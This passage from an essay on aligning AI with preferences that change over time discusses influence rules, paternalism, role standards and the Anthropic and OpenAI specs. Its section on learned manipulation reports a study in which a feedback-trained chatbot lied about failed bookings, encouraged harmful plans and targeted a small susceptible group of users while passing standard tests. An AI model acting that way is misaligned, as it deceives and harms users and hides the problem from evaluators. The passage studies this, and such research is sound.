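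A system could instead judge by what a person would have come to want without its influence. This standard allows for ordinary growth, but it rules out helping people develop in ways they could not have managed alone, and it would still push the poet into poetry. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the system from altering a person's natural development at all. A tutor who followed that rule could not teach a pupil to love mathematics. The system could also treat one version of the person as the correct judge, as coherent extrapolated volition does with an idealised self, but someone would then have to justify the choice.

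They propose that a system should act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, it should pick one that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future self would prefer its own career, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

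For the woman, the result depends on what she would do without the assistant. If she would read every evening, her first self values the assistant doing nothing at 30. Any evening with the feed would lower that score, so the assistant has to leave her alone. If she would otherwise stare at the wall, which both selves value at 0, then books, the feed and every mixture of the two are acceptable, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

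Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules they compare either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their small, invented examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. Their model also makes it hard to represent what people think about how they change. The woman might be happy for her taste to drift from novels to films but not to the feed, and she could say so before the ten evenings began. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest adding them to it.

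### Manipulation learned from feedback

In the ten-day example, the assistant already knows that it will do better by changing the woman. A real system would have to discover this during training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a chatbot trained for users' approval learns to manipulate them when that earns better ratings. The researchers started with a small chatbot that already had safety training and used other language models to play the users. These simulated users asked for emotional support, advice, help with bookings or answers to political questions, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on their feedback.

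Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans when the user would reward it. It also learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error.

In one setting, the researchers made only 2% of users reward bad behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation, and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It learned this without being programmed to, because treating the two groups differently earned it more approval than treating everyone alike.

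Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect only two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding standard safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking.

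The main limitation is that the users were programs, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The effect also appeared in other models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The experiment also differs from the woman's case. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had and did not change what they would want a month later. Training covered only one or two turns of conversation. Training on up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether planning further ahead made manipulation worse.

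Evidence from real people supports parts of this account. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. OpenAI's withdrawn update of 2025 and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that users' approval can reward behaviour that is bad for them. The Facebook experiment suggests that using a product can also change how much people value it. Together, these findings make it plausible that a system could learn to change people's lasting wants because doing so increases its reward, but none of them shows a deployed system doing this.

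Personalisation probably increases the risk, because an assistant that remembers the woman's past conversations could learn which tricks work on her. A chatbot trained on paid raters' judgements usually has no information about who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should govern how preferences form instead of treating them as a fixed target. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, because every interface makes some things easier to notice and do than others. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, all of which can change as a person uses a system. Their model separates what the AI does from how designers arrange the interaction. For example, the woman's assistant might choose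 which video to suggest, while its designers decide whether the next one starts automatically.

The system tries to improve the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction when she looks back at the end |
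| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to what they would have been under some baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | No increase in the factual errors that affect her preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More care to keep her options open when the system is unsure what she wants |

Ten evenings with the feed could meet several of these. Her last self is the one looking back, and it gives the feed 5, so she would endorse what happened. Her preferences might also become more coherent. At first she watches videos while wishing to be a reader, and that conflict disappears if the feed destroys the wish. Kanwal and Tran intend coherence to support people's deeper commitments, but their formula measures only the amount of conflict, not which preference changed to reduce it. She might also hold no false beliefs about either kind of evening.

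Much then depends on bounded influence, which limits how far the system may move her preferences from the baseline. Suppose that without the assistant her values would have stayed at 3 for books and 1 for the feed, and that the feed changes them to 1 and 5. Adding the two changes gives a distance of 2 + 4 = 6, while the straight-line distance is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5. A limit of 5 would therefore rule out the feed under the first measure but not the second. Kanwal and Tran mention both measures and don't choose between them. They also describe one of their limits as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at any moment, so it would allow her preferences to move all the way to the cap overnight.

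Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they also leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict or regret, how much of either to tolerate, which baseline to use, and how to measure errors in people's beliefs. Their paper reports no experiments. A system cannot observe preferences directly, so it would have to infer them from behaviour and language, which would require the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Kanwal and Tran regard these gaps as questions for research. They also suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence, which seems sensible, since a personal assistant that the woman uses every evening needs more scrutiny than a website she visits once.

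A company could roughly estimate how much an adaptive assistant changes its users. It could give a randomly chosen group an assistant that doesn't adapt to them and, after three months, compare their choices and stated preferences with those of users whose assistant does adapt. The comparison wouldn't show whether the changes were good for people.

The hardest choice is the baseline for judging how the system has changed people. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system is inadequate where discrimination, addiction or violence already affects what they want. In 1869, a system that kept women's preferences close to what they would otherwise have been would have preserved the training Mill described. A designer who wants a better baseline has to decide which changes in a person would be improvements, and the person's present preferences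 alone can't settle that.

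## Well-being and role standards as targets instead of preferences

A designer could judge changes in a person by whether they make her life go better. The system would then aim at her well-being and treat what she does and says as evidence of how to promote it. Alternatively, the designer could ask how a good assistant would treat her and have the system meet that standard. Her preferences would then matter roughly as a patient's wishes matter to a doctor, who takes them seriously but doesn't see satisfying them as the job.

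### Aiming at a person's interest

Gabriel turns to well-being because a rational and informed person could still want something ruinous. Some philosophers argue that a rational person must have worthwhile ends. On their view, a man who gives up his health and friendships to count the blades of grass in a field is irrational, even if he pursues that goal effectively. Gabriel thinks designers can't rely on this view because people disagree too much about which ends reason requires.

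Gabriel finds less disagreement about what makes a life go well. The most widespread accounts include health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Researchers can't observe a person's interests directly, but they can find out whether she sleeps or has friends, and ask people what they think their well-being consists in. Gabriel adds that a system that aimed at well-being would not help people harm themselves and, in a group, would be less likely to harm one person for the sake of another. He therefore suggests, as a rough limit on acceptable AI, that it should not act against human interests.

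That limit is easier to accept than making well-being the whole goal, and Gabriel gives several reasons not to go that far. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle her to steal. Punishing an innocent man would be wrong even if it prevented violence. A designer would also have to decide whether the interests of animals and of people not yet born count. And some things, such as the natural environment, may matter for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests.

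Agreeing on a list of goods leaves many questions unanswered, even for one person. Suppose the woman with the video feed has an assistant that aims to promote her well-being, and the only way it can get her to read is by hiding the feed.

| Good | She watches the feed | The assistant hides the feed and she reads |
|---|---|---|
| Health | She sleeps an hour less | She sleeps well |
| Education | She picks up a recipe | She finishes a novel about the Irish famine |
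| Relationships | She has videos to talk about at work | She reads alone |
| Self-worth | She feels she has wasted the evening | She feels like a reader |
| Autonomy | She did what she chose to do | Her phone made the choice for her |

Most people would agree that everything in the left-hand column matters, but would disagree about how much sleep a good conversation is worth. Autonomy makes this harder, because it is on the list and also counts against steering her towards the other goods. Let d be how much better the novel is for her on the other four goods taken together, and a how much worse off she is for losing the choice. A system that aims at her well-being should hide the feed only if d > a. Designers using the same list could therefore build very different assistants. If they set a high, the assistant will nearly always do as she asks, and if they set it low, it will often override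 her for her own good.

Her preferences can be evidence here. The list might favour an evening class, for example, though philosophers dispute whether a class that didn't interest her could do her any good. If she has dropped out of two classes but sung in a choir for ten years, the choir is probably a better way for her to learn something and see people.

### Paternalism and predicted regret

Hiding the feed would be paternalistic, because it would interfere with an adult's choice against her will and for her own good. Mill argued against such interference in *On Liberty* (1859). His Harm Principle, as Gabriel summarises it, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Mill thought that others could advise a man, plead with him or reproach him, but that his own good did not justify forcing him. He did not apply the principle to children. It also does not protect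 the domestic tyrant, because he harms his family, and Mill would let the law defend them.

One of Mill's reasons was that ordinary adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. That might not hold against a system that had recorded three hundred of the woman's evenings and asked her about each one the next morning. It could well predict her regrets better than she does, since people tend to underestimate how long they will spend on their apps.

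She may still know things that it does not. Suppose that on 100 evenings when she is about to open the feed, the system predicts that she will regret 60 of them, and it would be right about 48. If it blocks the feed on all 60, it spares her 48 bad evenings and costs her 12 good ones. If it only warns her, suppose she heeds 30 of the 48 correct warnings but just 2 of the 12 mistaken ones, because on the others she knows, say, that tomorrow's early meeting is off. Let a bad evening cost her 1 and a lost good evening cost her c. The net gains are then

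blocking: 48 − 12c

warning: 30 − 2c.

Warning is better if c is more than 1.8. If she minds losing a good evening only as much as she minds having a bad one, blocking is better, by 36 to 28. These numbers are invented, but they show that Mill's argument from knowledge can hold even if the system predicts her regrets better than she does. She must often be able to tell when the system is wrong, and wrongly stopping her must be bad enough, so the argument would fail if the system never made mistakes.

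Regret is also an imperfect guide to harm. She might regret an evening that gave her a rest she needed, so a system that predicted her regrets perfectly would still sometimes be wrong about what is good for her.

Mill had other reasons that do not depend on who predicts better. He thought people develop judgement only by using it, so someone who never makes her own choices will not learn to choose well. This matters more when she chooses a career than when she spends another Thursday on the sofa, which probably teaches her very little. He also warned that when the public interferes with private conduct, it usually imposes its own tastes. A company also has commercial interests. If it sold e-books, for example, it would profit from a finding that its customers regret watching videos, and outsiders might be unable to check that finding.

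Mill did allow one kind of interference that looks paternalistic. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. The woman's case is more like the risky bridge, since she knows what the feed is like and the assistant has time to warn her. Better forecasts make the warning more useful, so they strengthen the case for telling her what the system predicts much more than the case for taking the choice away.

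### The standards of a good assistant

Many people would also expect a good human assistant to respect her decision after a warning. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose making such expectations the target of alignment. They reject what they call the preferentist approach, which holds, among other things, that being aligned means satisfying the preferences of one or more people.

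They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Suppose the woman prefers the novel because it helps her sleep. If she starts working nights, that reason disappears. A system that had learned only her ranking would keep offering the novel just before her shift, while one that had learned the reason could work out that she now needs something else.

Describing her preferences with a single reward function also assumes that she can say how much of one good makes up for losing another. She may have no answer when the goods are resting and being a reader. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that can leave options unranked. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trades. For example, a driver may be willing to tell a route planner how many minutes a road must save to justify its toll.

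Preferences also vary with context and change over time, as the woman's do, so it is unclear what aligning an assistant with them would mean.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards, which could differ from one system to another.

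The proposal is attractive partly because human assistants often do their jobs well without knowing what their employers really prefer. Suppose an executive tells his assistant to keep Thursday afternoons free for his daughter's football matches, and later asks her to book a client for a Thursday afternoon. She reminds him of the match, and books the client if he still wants her to. She can do this without working out whether he cares more about his daughter or his job. She also doesn't lie that the client has cancelled to get him to the match, even if he would thank her for it afterwards.

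Such standards could rule out some of the influence that preference-based rules allow. An assistant that changed the woman's tastes to make her easier to please would be a bad assistant even if she was delighted with the result. But a standard this general doesn't determine how often the assistant should remind her, or whether introducing her to a new kind of music counts as improper influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their paper a critical review and a research agenda, and say they don't aim to argue decisively for any one thesis.

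### Whether agreement brings preferences back

Someone could object that people will negotiate standards according to their preferences. A video company will want assistants that open its app promptly, and busy parents will want fewer reminders. If designers then choose standards by counting votes, they will still be adding up preferences, though about rules rather than how to spend an evening.

Judging a standard is different from saying what one would like. A smoker may want her doctor to say nothing about cigarettes and still think that a good doctor would mention them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current training methods for mixing up the two kinds of answer. A rater asked which of two replies is more honest might choose the one she likes less, and a developer who recorded her answer as a preference would misread it. People can also agree on a standard for different reasons. A hedonist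 and a nun could both accept that an assistant should not hide things from an adult who asks for them, though they would disagree about how that adult should live.

However, the objection is right that someone must decide who takes part in the negotiation and what makes its result fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour approaches based on agreement, including contractualism. Contractualism holds roughly that a principle is justified if nobody it affects could reasonably reject it, but we can't learn what counts as reasonable from a survey of preferences.

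The history of human roles suggests that agreement alone does not make a role's standards fair. Many of the wives Mill wrote about in 1869 would have agreed that a good wife submits to her husband, because men had brought them up to believe it. If designers had asked everyone concerned to agree on the standards of a good wife, they might well have got the same answer. Role standards make a system less dependent on what a person wants at the moment, but somebody still has to judge whether the standards are fair, just as somebody has to weigh the goods on a list.

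### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim at

Developers already write standards for their assistants. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Joe Carlsmith, who imagined galaxy Joe, wrote significant parts of it. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026.

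Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's immediate request, the goals behind it, standards the user has not mentioned, her autonomy and her well-being. A user who asks for a word that means "happy" probably wants several to choose from. A user who asks Claude to fix a bug wants a program that works, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude can object to the way she wants the bug fixed but should still fix it that way. Claude should also give weight to her long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

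Anthropic treats a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection, which is a test of idealised preference. A user who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want, and admits that balancing their well-being against their autonomy is difficult. A company that builds a product on Claude can adjust some of this behaviour within Anthropic's limits, so a video company's assistant might not treat the woman exactly as Claude would by default.

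OpenAI has changed its emphasis over the past year. An earlier Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) called the assistant fundamentally a tool for empowering users and developers, and aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on understanding people's intentions and values, so that models can use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The new version names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which is close to a role standard. OpenAI had already compared its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" when it announced a previous version.

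*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that bears most directly on the woman's evenings. OpenAI does not want a model to optimise for immediate approval or to decide privately what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. It can tell a user that she might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mill's bystander at the risky bridge follows much the same rule.

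OpenAI applies this to cases where a person's earlier wishes conflict with a later request. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he then asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms that he wants to make an exception. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user comparing job offers who has previously said that she values predictable hours. The model may use that priority if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. It may also answer from a particular point of view if a user asks for one, but it should not infer such a wish from what the user seems to want to hear.

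The companies differ mainly in the role they give well-being. Anthropic lists it among the things Claude should weigh, while OpenAI starts from what people intend and has the model raise possible regrets for them to consider. This could matter for a user who has never said she wants to watch less. Anthropic lets Claude infer that a kind of engagement is not in her interest, but OpenAI's model would have to find something she might have overlooked. If she asked for the feed anyway, both companies' principles appear to favour giving it to her.

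Mowshowitz objects that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The sweets example supports him, because a single exception is easy to handle. Suppose the woman asks her assistant in March to keep her off the feed on weeknights, then confirms an exception every weeknight in April. By May she confirms out of habit. If the assistant stops asking for confirmation, it drops a rule she asked for, and if it refuses to open the feed, it overrules her. A good human assistant would probably wait for a quiet moment at the weekend and ask whether she still wanted the rule.

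Both documents are evidence of what the companies intend, and neither company claims that its models always behave that way. Anthropic says Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The research on flattery and regret does not test whether models follow these documents. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, and Cheng and colleagues ran their live chats with GPT-4o, long before OpenAI's latest revision. A direct test could give a model the woman's rule from March and a month of confirmed exceptions, and record what it does when she asks for the feed again.
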